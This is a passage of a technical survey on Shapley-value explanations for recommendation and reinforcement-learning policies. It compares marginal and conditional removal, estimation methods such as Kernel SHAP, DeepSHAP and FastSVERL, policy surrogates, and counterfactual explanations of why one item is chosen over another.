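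The behaviour row explains why the app offers this user a clip 90% of the time, compared with 50% of visits overall. It attributes 28 points of the 40-point difference to the finished clip and 12 to the evening. The 12 points reflect what the evening indicates about the user, because the policy would offer clips just as often at any other hour.

In the outcome row, an app that used neither feature would offer the clip half the time in (1,1), and the user would watch for 7 more minutes on average. Using both features raises this to 9.4. F receives 1.68 of the extra 2.4 minutes and E receives 0.72. Removing the hour from the real app would not reduce viewing time at all, because the app would still have F. The hour gets its credit from the ordering in which it is added first and substitutes for the missing F.

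In the prediction row, a forecaster with no information expects 8.6 minutes, the average for all visits. Learning both features raises the forecast by 0.8 minutes, of which 0.56 goes to the finished clip and 0.24 to the evening. These amounts are smaller than the outcome credits because the forecaster assumes throughout that the app chooses with full information.

F receives 70% of the credit in every row, but only because the policy and the viewing times both depend on F alone. The split changes in state (1,0), where a daytime user has finished a clip and the probability of a clip is again 0.9. Knowing only that it is daytime gives 0.26, so F receives 0.52 and E receives −0.12. The hour appears to count against a clip, although the policy gives the evening user the same probability. Marginal removal gives F 0.40 and E 0 in both states.

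### Credit for information or credit for use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider conditional removal a mistake. In one of their examples, which is close to the app, two features are always equal, and the model returns the first without using the second. Conditional removal splits the credit evenly between them, while marginal removal gives the unused feature none, which they consider the only sensible answer.

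They make a causal argument that distinguishes a person's true attributes from the values entered into the program. The hour and the finished clip may have a common cause in the world, such as free time after work, but each input acts on the program's output separately, and an analyst can change one without changing the others. To measure an input's effect, the analyst should fix it and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. This method, called marginal removal, requires no knowledge of how the attributes influence one another in the world.

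Sundararajan and Najmi add that a feature's conditional credit can fall when a change in that feature raises the model's output. In one of their examples, the output is 100*x* + *y*, and the data contain three equally common (*x*, *y*) records: (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Raising *y* from 0 to 1 while *x* stays at 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers the credit for *y* from about +16 to −8. This happens because *y* = 0 occurs only when *x* = 1, so it receives credit for indicating that *x* has added 100 to the output.

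They also show that conditional removal can fail when feature values are rare. If a value occurs in only one record, knowing it identifies the record. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, so on average every feature gets the same amount. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and seven of the ten features had no effect on its predictions. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical credit.

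This problem is serious for recommenders, whose states often contain long histories and exact times. If the example app recorded the second of each visit instead of an evening flag, and no two visits shared a second, F and the time would receive 0.2 each. Averaging over similar records avoids exact ties, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the credits then depended on how similar the records had to be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so analysts have to approximate it. A conditional attribution therefore depends on a second model as well as the recommender.

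One argument for conditional removal is that it credits features for the information they carry. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on every subset of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The conditional credits for the original model closely matched these gains. Conditional credit for a recommendation policy can likewise be read as measuring how much a feature helps someone predict what the policy will do.

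The disagreement is clearest over fairness, where both sides use nearly the same example. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that obeys a rule against using some feature. Conditional removal may still give that feature credit and lead an auditor to think the model broke the rule. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. Marginal removal gave sex no credit in the new network, whereas conditional removal produced similar explanations for both networks.

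Frye and colleagues call the zero a failure because the second network treats men and women almost exactly as the first one did. That is right if the auditor wants to know whether predictions differ between men and women, but zero is close to the truth if the question is whether the network uses the entry for sex. Neither method is wrong about the network, and the dispute is partly about what a fairness rule should forbid.

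*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports another argument, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is persuasive if *v(S)* is the output someone should expect after learning the values of the features in *S*. It is less persuasive against Janzing and colleagues, who want to know what happens to the output when someone changes an input.

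### Impossible inputs

Marginal removal can also run the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, and training doesn't ensure that the model's output there is reliable. This separate weakness remains even when the analyst only wants to know which inputs the program uses. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional attributions, gives this as one reason marginal credits can mislead when features are highly dependent.

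Frye and colleagues tested the problem on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each record had 20 noisy readings of a hidden value, either 0 or 1. All the readings followed that value in normal records, but the first five followed the opposite value in outliers. A detector found every outlier, so a correct attribution should have ranked those five readings highest. Marginal removal failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level, because it combined records with different hidden values and so created new outliers. Conditional removal made far fewer errors, but in this experiment it used the true distribution of the data, which nobody has for a real recommender.

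A small change to the example app shows that marginal attributions can depend on inputs that never occur. Suppose every evening visit followed a finished clip and no daytime visit did, so only (1,1) and (0,0) occurred. One version of the app uses only F, and another uses only E. For any real user, both versions offer a clip with the same probability. Marginal removal gives the whole 0.4 to F in the first version and to E in the second, and the difference comes entirely from states that no user is in. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.2 in both versions.

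Janzing and colleagues could reasonably answer that the two versions are different programs, and that marginal removal identifies which input each one uses. The difference would matter if people began to finish clips in the morning. But marginal removal's sensitivity to this difference also allows manipulation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes earlier work in which researchers controlled a model's marginal explanation by changing the model only on unrealistic inputs. An operator could do the same to a recommender without changing any of its recommendations.

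Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal for policies, mainly because they think a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted. They also argue that the great advantage of marginal removal, which is that unused features get zero credit, rarely matters in practice because neural networks tend to use every input at least a little. The second argument seems weaker. If a network barely uses the hour, the hour's marginal credit would usually be close to zero, but its conditional credit could still be large.

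### Which removal suits which question

Marginal removal suits questions about what the program uses. If a user asks what prompted a clip, assigning 12 points to the evening would falsely suggest that the app used the time of day. Marginal removal avoids this. Before relying on it, the analyst should check how often it combines features into states unlike any in the log, and group features that nearly always occur together.

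Conditional removal is the better choice for questions about information. For example, an auditor may ask how closely recommendations follow users' age. Marginal removal could entirely miss that relationship if the policy infers something similar to age from viewing history.

Outcome attributions usually call for conditional removal too, because they measure how well the app could do with less information. An app that knew only the hour and used what the hour reveals about F would offer a clip in (1,1) with probability 0.74 and earn 8.44 minutes. Marginal removal describes an app that knows it is evening but guesses F as if it didn't know the hour, and this app would earn only 7 minutes. Marginal removal therefore understates what the available information is worth.

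Neither method shows what causes what in the world, for example whether moving a user's visit to the evening would lead to more clips. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of removal for this purpose, based on assumptions about which features influence which others. It separates a feature's direct contribution from the part that passes through other features. If the evening makes people more likely to finish clips, E receives the same 0.12 as under conditional removal, all of it indirect, but E receives nothing if free time causes both the evening visits and the finished clips. The log alone may not show which explanation is true, because the correlation between F and E fits both.

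## Computing attributions at scale and summarising a whole policy

The example app needs only four values of the characteristic function for each explanation, and each value is an average over at most four states. A real recommender needs far more values, each averaged over far more states. With *n* features, each of the $2^n$ subsets needs its own average over visited states. Beechey and Şimşek therefore put the number of terms in one exact explanation at $2^n$ times the number of states. In a version of Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states, that is more than three billion terms. They could still compute exact behaviour and prediction attributions for that game, but not outcome attributions. A history of 50 videos, with each video as a feature, has about $10^{15}$ subsets.

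### Sampling, least squares and a backward pass

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so the simplest approximation averages over a random sample of orders. For each order, the program starts with every feature unknown, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The Permutation estimator in the SHAP package also runs each order backwards. In state (1,1), revealing F before E gives F a credit of 0.40, and the reverse order gives it 0.16. Their average, 0.28, is exact because two features have only two orders.

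With more features, a small sample can give badly wrong credits. In the cooking-video example, the exact credits were 0.4 for the hour and 0.1 for each video. If the program samples only the order "hour, first video, second video" and its reverse, the hour receives 0.3, the first video 0.3 and the second video nothing. The total is still 0.6 because the movements along any order add up to it, so a correct total is no evidence that the sample was large enough.

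Sampling makes no assumptions about how the policy works internally, but each sampled order requires *n* + 1 values of *v*, and the attributions have to be recomputed for every new state and every change to the policy.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for credits that add up, within each subset, to roughly the change in output that the subset produces:

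$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S} w(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The sum covers every subset except the empty and the full one, and the credits must satisfy efficiency. The weights are largest for very small and nearly complete subsets. With eight features, a subset of one feature has 20 times the weight of a subset of four. In state (1,1), knowing F alone raises the probability of a clip by 0.40 and knowing E alone raises it by 0.24, but the two credits must add up to 0.40. Because both subsets have the same weight, the best fit subtracts 0.12 from each value. This gives F a credit of 0.28 and E a credit of 0.12, which are the exact Shapley values.

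Fitting Kernel SHAP's regression to all subsets of features gives exact Shapley values for any policy, linear or not. The error comes from fitting it to only a sample of subsets. In the usual software, both Kernel SHAP and the Permutation estimator use marginal removal, which fills in missing features with values from a set of background records.

In *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Chen (2023) timed these methods on a simulated advertising bidder. Each run explained 200 bids using 800 background records. Accuracy here means how closely the credits matched those from the exact calculation.

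| Estimator | Accuracy, 4 features | Time, 4 features | Accuracy, 8 features | Time, 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6 min | 100% | 1 h 13 min |
| Permutation | 99% | 4 h 22 min | 94% | 4 h 25 min |
| Kernel | 85% | 21 min | 88% | 7 h 4 min |
| Random subsets | 84% | 18 min | 82% | 19 min |

With so few features, exact calculation was faster than the Permutation estimator and, at eight features, also faster than Kernel SHAP. At 16 features the exact method no longer ran, and Kernel SHAP took more than 40 hours. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Kernel SHAP fell 15 points short with four features, which have only 14 subsets besides the empty and full sets. A fit to all 14 would be exact, so the shortfall probably has a cause other than subset sampling. It may come from randomness in the bids, or from the accuracy measure, which divides by credits that can be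 close to zero.

DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, uses the structure of a neural network instead of querying it repeatedly. It runs the network on the state to be explained and on a reference state, then works backwards from the output. At each unit it divides the change in output by the change in input, and it multiplies these ratios together, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. It then averages the results over several reference states. Each reference state takes about one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of subsets.

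DeepSHAP is fast because it treats each unit as if it responded in proportion to its input. This can make its attributions differ from the Shapley values. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, 2*x* + *y* − 2), and both inputs are 0 in the reference state and 1 in the state to be explained. The output rises from 0 to 1, and DeepSHAP attributes two thirds of the rise to *x* and one third to *y*. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither input can raise the output alone.

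DeepSHAP also needs access to the network's weights. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had this access in *TalkToAgent*, where they used DeepSHAP to explain an agent that sets the voltages of two pumps in a system of water tanks. If a recommender passes its network's scores through filters and quotas, DeepSHAP can explain only part of the decision.

### Training a network to explain: FastSVERL

Beechey and Şimşek avoid repeating the calculation for every state by training networks to produce the explanations. Their method, FastSVERL, starts with a network that estimates the characteristic function. For a behaviour attribution, training repeatedly samples a visited state, an action and a subset *S*, and replaces every feature outside *S* with a placeholder value that never occurs in real states. The network is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the policy's probability for the action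 from the remaining features. Placeholders are legitimate here because this network, unlike the recommender, has been trained on inputs that contain them.

The network can't predict perfectly because several states look the same once some features are hidden. In the example app, if the only visible feature is that it is evening, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0.74, the same average that conditional removal uses. The expected loss for this input can't fall below 0.10, so a loss that levels off above zero isn't a sign of failure.

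A separate network then learns the Shapley values. It takes a state and an action and outputs one credit per feature. Its training loss is the weighted least-squares error from Kernel SHAP, averaged over visited states and actions, with the estimated characteristic function in place of *v*. After training, one pass through this network explains a decision. Nothing forces its raw outputs $\hat\phi_i$ to satisfy efficiency, so a final correction divides the discrepancy equally:

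$$\phi_i=\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\Big(v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j\Big)$$

Beechey and Şimşek prove that this gives exact Shapley values for every visited state if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Otherwise, the correction makes the credits add up to the right total but may leave them wrongly divided among the features. If the network credited F with 0.34 and E with 0.06 in state (1,1), the credits would already add up to the correct total of 0.40, so the correction would not fix either one. The correction can also give a small credit to a feature that should get none.

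Outcome attributions need a third network, which estimates the return when the policy lacks some features in one state. This value network takes the state to be explained and the feature subset *S* as extra inputs, so a single network can cover every combination of the two. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, which compares its estimate for one state with the reward and its estimate for the next state.

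The value network can be trained on new or stored data. New data would come from a recommender that sometimes ignores features, which would make its recommendations somewhat worse for users. With stored data, the network learns action values, and the program weights them by the partial-information probabilities. Training converged faster with stored data in the authors' test, but this approach works only if the records cover the relevant states. The outcome network has no proof of convergence, because none is generally known for deep networks trained this way.

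All of these networks should learn from states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them. If only older data exists, Beechey and Şimşek weight each record by the current policy's probability of the logged action divided by the older policy's. In a small version of Mastermind, this reduced the error, but fresh data still gave a lower one. In a seven-state grid, raw weights did worse than no weights, and weights rescaled to sum to one in each batch did best.

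These weights may not correct the mix of states. Suppose an older version of the app offered a clip half the time in state (1,1). Records of clips would get a weight of 1.8 and records of films 0.2. These average to 1, so the state would count as much as it did without the weights. The same is true of any state where the older policy had some chance of taking each action that the current one takes. It is unclear, then, why the weights helped in Mastermind.

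If a recommender keeps learning, its explanations must be updated as its policy changes. FastSVERL can keep training its explanation networks on the same data that updates the policy. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors rose sharply when the agent was improving fastest. Errors stayed fairly low with 10 or 50, so keeping explanations up to date may require much more training than the policy itself.

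### What the FastSVERL experiments establish

The most complete test uses a small version of the game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, for which exact values can be computed for comparison. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome Shapley values. Networks that learned from other networks' estimates ended with larger errors than those that learned from exact values. For probabilities, a mean squared error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical error of 0.1, which is almost as large as the hour's whole credit of 0.12 in the example app.

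Beechey and Şimşek counted the training updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01 on grids with different numbers of dimensions. The count grew with the number of states, but adding features without adding states made little difference. They also tested Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Across these games, the behaviour function converged in 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the Shapley network in 0.7 to 0.8 million.

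Convergence shows only that training settled, not that the attributions are accurate, because nobody can compute the true values for games of this size. For outcome attributions, the final loss of the Shapley network was 0.16 with 24 features, 0.63 with 30 and 0.76 with 36. Larger rewards in the longer games may explain part of the increase, but the increase gives no reason to trust the attributions. The authors did not record computing time or hardware, so the number of updates is the only measure of how much computation training took.

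They also found a variant that needs less computation because it drops the characteristic network. For each subset, it picks one visited state that agrees with the known features and uses the policy's probability there as a noisy estimate of *v*. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training and was as accurate as using exact values. The variant depends on finding other states that match the known features. If every user's history is unique, the only match for a long list of known videos is often the original state, so those videos appear to determine the recommendation completely.

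FastSVERL trains its network on actions drawn with equal probability, from at most 81 in these games. In a catalogue of a million videos, nearly every draw would be an item the policy almost never recommends to a given user, so the network would mostly learn to output zeros. An engineer would probably have to draw items from a shortlist of plausible candidates instead.

### From single decisions to a whole policy

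An attribution explains one state. The usual summary of a whole policy averages the size of each feature's credit, ignoring its sign, over many visited states. In the example app, the behaviour credits for offering a clip under conditional removal are:

| State (F, E) | Share of visits | Credit to F | Credit to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.52 | 0.12 |
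| (0, 0) | 0.4 | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Weighted by visits, the signed credits average to zero for both features. The averages of their absolute values are 0.328 for F and 0.12 for E, so the hour appears to account for about a quarter of the policy's behaviour. Marginal removal gives 0.40 for F and 0 for E, and averaging does not remove this disagreement. The summary also hides features that matter a great deal to a few people, because a credit of 0.5 in 1% of visits adds only 0.005 to the average.

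A ranking of features doesn't show how the policy uses them. To explain this, some researchers fit a surrogate, a simple, readable model such as a decision tree that imitates the policy. Qian and Zhao (2026) build one from Shapley values in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which extends SILVER, an earlier method for tasks with two actions, to video games with 9 and 18 actions.

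Qian and Zhao first compute the Shapley values for every recorded state and use them to group the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they find the state whose Shapley values are closest to halfway between the two centres. The original SILVER inferred the actions for these borderline states from the clusters, whereas Qian and Zhao get them by running the trained policy on the states ("RL-guided labelling"). They then fit the surrogate to the labelled states.

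This leaves very few examples to learn from. Nine actions form 36 pairs and 18 actions form 153, so 1,000 recorded episodes of a game can be reduced to a few dozen examples. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate agreed with the policy in 82.9% of states but played much worse. In a racing game, a decision tree agreed in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the policy it was meant to explain. The number of pairs would also be unmanageable in a recommender, since 1,000 items form almost 500,000 pairs.

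*ReShap*, which both of these authors also worked on, trains the surrogate on every recorded state and action instead of using the borderline states. It no longer uses the Shapley values to fit the surrogate and only reports them alongside it as commentary. The table gives each surrogate's score as a percentage of the original policy's score. PPO, DQN and A2C are standard algorithms for training the policy.

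| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

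The table leaves out the A2C policies for the first two games because they only repeated a single action, which any surrogate can copy. Linear regression fails because it predicts an action's number, and these numbers are only labels. Item numbers in a catalogue would cause the same problem.

The last row shows that a surrogate can agree with the policy more often than another and still perform worse. The tree agreed with the policy in 78% of states and earned less than half its score, while logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned nearly twice its score. Disagreements accumulate over a sequence of decisions. If they were independent, a surrogate that agrees 78% of the time would match ten decisions in a row about 8% of the time.

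The researchers treat the score as their main measure, but agreement with the policy matters more if the purpose is to explain it. In the example app, the policy offers the worse item a tenth of the time. A surrogate that always offered the better item would outperform the policy because it left out that behaviour.

The surrogates are also less readable than one would expect from their scores. The published trees are cut to three levels, but the scores come from the full trees, so nobody knows how well the readable version imitates the policy. For Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, the trees split on numbers with no known meaning, such as "feature 13", that a neural network extracted from the screen. LunarLander is easier to interpret because its features are physical quantities, such as vertical speed, which had the largest average credit under all three algorithms. A recommender's surrogate would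 need similarly meaningful inputs, such as genres or viewing times, instead of embeddings.

### Advertising and recommendation

Chen's thesis studies a problem close to recommendation. An advertiser's program sees some features of an opportunity to show an advert, chooses one of 12 adverts and decides how much to bid. If it wins the auction, its reward is the value of the resulting clicks minus the price. A separate component chooses the advert, which is the decision most like a recommendation, but SHAP explains only the size of the bid. The reward is immediate, so the study doesn't test attributions of a long-run return.

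The auctions took place in a simulator, so Chen could control the inputs. Chen drew each of eight features at random and multiplied it by a weight between −4 and 8, assuming that features with a wider range would influence the bid more. Averaged over 200 auctions, the feature with weight 8 had the largest credit and the feature with weight 0 had the smallest, but the order of the others was unclear. In one auction, the program bid 0.55, compared with an average of 0.92, and the feature with weight 8 accounted for about half of the difference.

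The result for the zero weight is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature multiplied by zero has the same value in every record. Replacing it with a background value changes nothing, so its credit would be zero for any bidder. The features were also independent, which avoids the hardest problem in setting up an attribution for real users. Chen trained the bidder once for each setting, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance.

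Nguyen and colleagues explain recommendations using film data, but they check which past films changed the list and do not measure any later return. Work on reinforcement-learning agents has mostly dealt with machines. Beechey and Şimşek cite eleven earlier studies that used Shapley values to explain an agent's behaviour or predictions. The titles mention traffic signals, drones, docking, robotic levers, factories and power grids, but none mentions a recommender. Beechey and Şimşek's experiments use only grids and Mastermind.

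## Explaining why one item was chosen over another

A Shapley attribution for the clip explains why its probability or value in state (1,1) differs from the average. The user may only be asking why the app offered a clip instead of a film. An analyst can answer by dividing the clip's lead over the film among the features, or by finding the smallest change to the user's history that would have put the film first. In the example app, the hour gets credit under the first approach but plays no part in the second.

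### Dividing the lead between two items

The output to explain is now the difference between two action values, $Q(s,\text{clip})-Q(s,\text{film})$. In state (1,1), this difference is 10 − 4 = 6 minutes. It is also 6 minutes in the other state with F = 1, and it is −2 minutes when F = 0. F = 1 and F = 0 each make up half of visits, so the average difference is 2 minutes. That leaves 6 − 2 = 4 minutes to attribute in state (1,1).

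Under conditional removal, knowing only F gives a lead of 6 minutes. Knowing only that it is evening gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 4.4 minutes. The credits are

$$\phi_F=\tfrac12(6-2)+\tfrac12(6-4.4)=2.8$$

$$\phi_E=\tfrac12(4.4-2)+\tfrac12(6-6)=1.2$$

The finished clip accounts for 2.8 of the 4 minutes, and the evening accounts for 1.2 because of what it reveals about F. Separate attributions for the two items give the same result:

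| Output | Average, minutes | In state (1,1) | Credit to F | Credit to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the clip | 8 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Value of the film | 6 | 4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Clip's lead over the film | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The last row is the first minus the second, and the linearity axiom guarantees this for any pair of items. If an analyst has already attributed both values using the same kind of removal and the same reference population, attributing the lead separately adds no new information.

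The subtraction is still useful because it removes effects that the two items share. If a finished clip added five minutes to the value of both items, F's credit for the film's value would change from −1.4 to +0.35, and the finished clip would seem to count in the film's favour. F's credit for the clip's lead would still be 2.8.

An item's rank is not a weighted sum of the two items' values, and neither is whether one item beats the other, so the analyst can't use linearity to combine the Shapley values already computed for each item. The analyst has to define the comparison first and then compute its Shapley values directly.

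A higher action value explains why a recommender chose one item over another only if the recommender ranks items by action value. Many policies produce probabilities without estimating a return. For these, the natural quantity to attribute is the difference between the two items' scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Attributing this difference explains why the policy favors one item, but not how long users would watch.

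### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, proposed attributing such differences under the name Counterfactual Shapley Values. They argued that existing Shapley methods for reinforcement learning could not show why an agent preferred one action to another in the same state. Their characteristic function for a subset *C* of the features is

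$$v(C)=Q^{C}(s_C,a^*)-Q^{C}(s_C,a)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action, $a$ is the alternative, and $Q^C$ is the action value that an agent learns when it can observe only the features in $C$. A second version averages the difference over all alternatives.

The claim that earlier methods could not compare actions is too strong. Shapley values are linear, so subtracting one action's attributions from another's gives the pairwise attributions. The paper's own results show this, starting with its first test, a grid of nine squares in which the best move is always to the right. In the top-left square, the attributions for moving right are 3.2 for the first coordinate and 7.8 for the second, and those for the next-best move are 3.2 and 5.8. The pairwise attributions are 0 and 2.0, which are the differences between these values. The same holds across the table, apart from rounding.

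The characteristic function differs from conditional removal in two ways. Shi and colleagues train a new agent for each subset of features, so the credits compare several agents rather than describe one fixed policy. With 20 features, this would require more than a million training runs. They also set the value of the empty subset to zero, so the credits add up to the whole lead rather than its difference from the average.

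Assigning zero to the empty subset changes the attributions in the example app. Suppose that retraining produced the same averages as conditional removal, so that F alone gives a lead of 6 minutes and E alone gives 4.4. F then receives 3.8 minutes and E receives 2.2, each one minute more than in the earlier calculation. The two extra minutes are the clip's average lead over all visits, which the method splits equally between the features even though it has nothing to do with this user.

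The grid results probably reflect this choice too. In eight of the nine squares, moving right beats the next-best move by about 2, so an attribution measured from the average lead would have almost nothing to divide between the coordinates. Measured from zero, the second coordinate, which changes when the agent moves right, gets an average credit of 2.1 to 3.7 in every square, while the first gets −0.8 to 0.4. The authors conclude that the second coordinate matters more to the decision, although the agent could choose correctly without knowing either one.

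This test also uses state values, so it compares the squares that the moves lead to. From the top-left square, moving up leaves the agent in place, and moving down takes it to a different square of equal value. Moving right leads both by 2 points, yet the credits are 0 and 2.0 against moving up, and −1.1 and 3.1 against moving down. The credits describe the features of the next squares, not those of the square where the agent chooses. In a recommender, this version would credit features of the user's state after the clip or the film, which is not what the user asked about. The paper recommends action values when the next state is hard to predict, as it is with people.

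In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a small grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. Shi and colleagues examine two squares where the best move is south. In one, south beats the second-best move by 0.12 on the first coordinate and 0.93 on the second, and beats the average alternative by 0.68 and 1.41. The position of this square appears in the paper once as (0,2) and once as [2,0], so it is unclear which coordinate is which. In the other square, one alternative risks a fall into a hole, and south beats the worst move by much more, 2.75 on the first coordinate and 2.64 on the second.

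The Taxi results have a more serious problem. The state has four features: the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state, the passenger has arrived and the best action is to drop them off. The average credits are −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2, and the authors point out that only the destination is positive. That fits intuition, but the credits total −1.52, and they should equal the best action's average lead, which cannot be negative. In a second state, where the taxi should pick up the passenger, they total −1.14. Either the learned values are inaccurate or the calculation departs from the stated formula, so these figures are weak evidence for the method.

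Averaging over the alternatives would also be awkward in a recommender, because in a large catalogue a comparison with the average alternative mostly explains why the user received something suitable at all. The runner-up, or an item the user names, makes a better comparison. (The paper's formula divides by the number of actions, including the best one, but the grid results divide by only the three alternatives.)

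*Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi and Liu, 2025) is a later version with the same two kinds of difference and tests in the same three settings, none of which is a recommender.

### The smallest change that reverses the choice

A counterfactual explanation answers the user's question with a different state in which the film would have come first. The example policy draws its offer at random, and even in (1,1) one user in ten sees a film. An analyst therefore has to define a changed recommendation as a change in the likelier item. With two features, it is easy to try every change:

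| Change to state (1,1) | New state | Probability of clip | Clip's lead, minutes | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Different hour | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Last clip not finished | (0, 1) | 0.1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0.1 | −2 | 0.4 |

Changing F reverses which item the policy prefers and which item leads to more viewing. Changing E affects neither, even though E received 1.2 minutes of the clip's lead and 12 points of its probability. These results are consistent because conditional Shapley credit includes what a feature reveals about the others, while the counterfactual holds the others fixed. An explanation for a user who wants to see films should therefore mention the unfinished clip, since coming back in the morning would not help.

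Marginal removal would also have given the hour no credit, but the two kinds of answer can still differ under it. In the earlier cooking-video example, the hour had a credit of 0.4 and each video 0.1. Removing one video doesn't change the recommendation, because the app needs only one of them. The smallest change that does is to the hour alone, so the explanation mentions neither video. If the user cannot change the hour, the smallest change left is to remove both videos.

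### How the search works

A long history has too many subsets of actions to try removing each one, so practical methods take shortcuts. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) explains recommenders based on personalised PageRank, which represent users, items and past actions as a network. These recommenders score an item by how often a random walk that keeps restarting from the user would reach it. Removing a past action deletes a link the walk could take. PRINCE calculates how much each action contributes to the recommended item's lead over a possible replacement, and uses these contributions to find a smallest set of actions whose removal changes the top recommendation. This avoids trying every subset, but the calculation depends on the random walk.

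ACCENT, which *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021) introduced, extends the idea to neural networks. For a recommended item *r* and a replacement *r\**, it looks for the smallest set *E* of past interactions that satisfies

$$\hat y^{-E}_{u,r}-\hat y^{-E}_{u,r^*}<0$$

where $\hat y^{-E}_{u,r}$ is the predicted score of item *r* for user *u* after the removal of *E*. This is again a lead between two items, but the aim is to bring it below zero and not to divide it. Retraining the network for every set would take too long, so ACCENT estimates the new scores with influence functions, a statistical tool for approximating how a trained model would change if one record were missing.

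*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the system recommended *John Wick* because the user had liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise have recommended *Mean Girls*. Suppose *John Wick* leads *Mean Girls* by 0.5 points, and the estimates attribute 0.3 of the lead to *Taken*, 0.25 to *The Equalizer* and 0.1 to a third film. Removing the films from the user's history in that order puts *Mean Girls* ahead after the second removal.

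This shortcut can fail when films have a combined effect. In the cooking example, each video appears to have no influence when removed alone, so ranking single removals would miss a pair that matters. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) tested several ways of running ACCENT. Repeating the greedy search after each removal could find smaller sets, but potentially with more errors. If a recommender reads the history as input, running it on the reduced history is a check that takes little computation.

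Shapley values can also guide the search. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček et al., 2025) describes earlier work that orders the interactions by their SHAP values before trying removals. In state (1,1), this search would try removing F first and succeed.

LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations) trains a second network to find the past items that explain a recommendation. The network takes a user's history and a recommended item, and gives each past item a score between 0 and 1. During training, the recommender stays fixed and is run on edited histories. Training favors scores for which the high-scoring items are enough to keep the recommendation and removing them pushes it down. A penalty on the scores keeps the set of high-scoring items small. After training, an analyst removes past items, starting with the highest score, until the recommender no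 longer recommends the item being explained.

LXR explains one item at a time, but Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, adapted it to pairs. They look for past items whose removal would put a lower-ranked item above a higher-ranked one. Their simplest version runs LXR for both items and combines the scores:

$$m_i=m_i^{\text{higher}}\,(1-m_i^{\text{lower}})$$

A past film that scores 0.9 for the higher item and 0.8 for the lower one gets a combined score of 0.18, because removing it would hurt both items. A film with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.54 and is a better candidate for removal. This resembles subtracting one item's attribution from the other's, but no axiom guarantees that using the combined scores will produce the smallest set that reverses the ranking. Two other versions train the explainer directly on the comparison. Sets that reverse a ranking could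 be found on several datasets.

### Reinforcement learning as the search method

Some papers that mention "reinforcement learning", "counterfactual" and "recommendation" in their titles or abstracts use reinforcement learning to find explanations, rather than explaining a recommender that uses it. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation* (Zhou and Sun, 2025), for example, explains models that predict the next item from an anonymous session, such as a series of clicks in an online shop.

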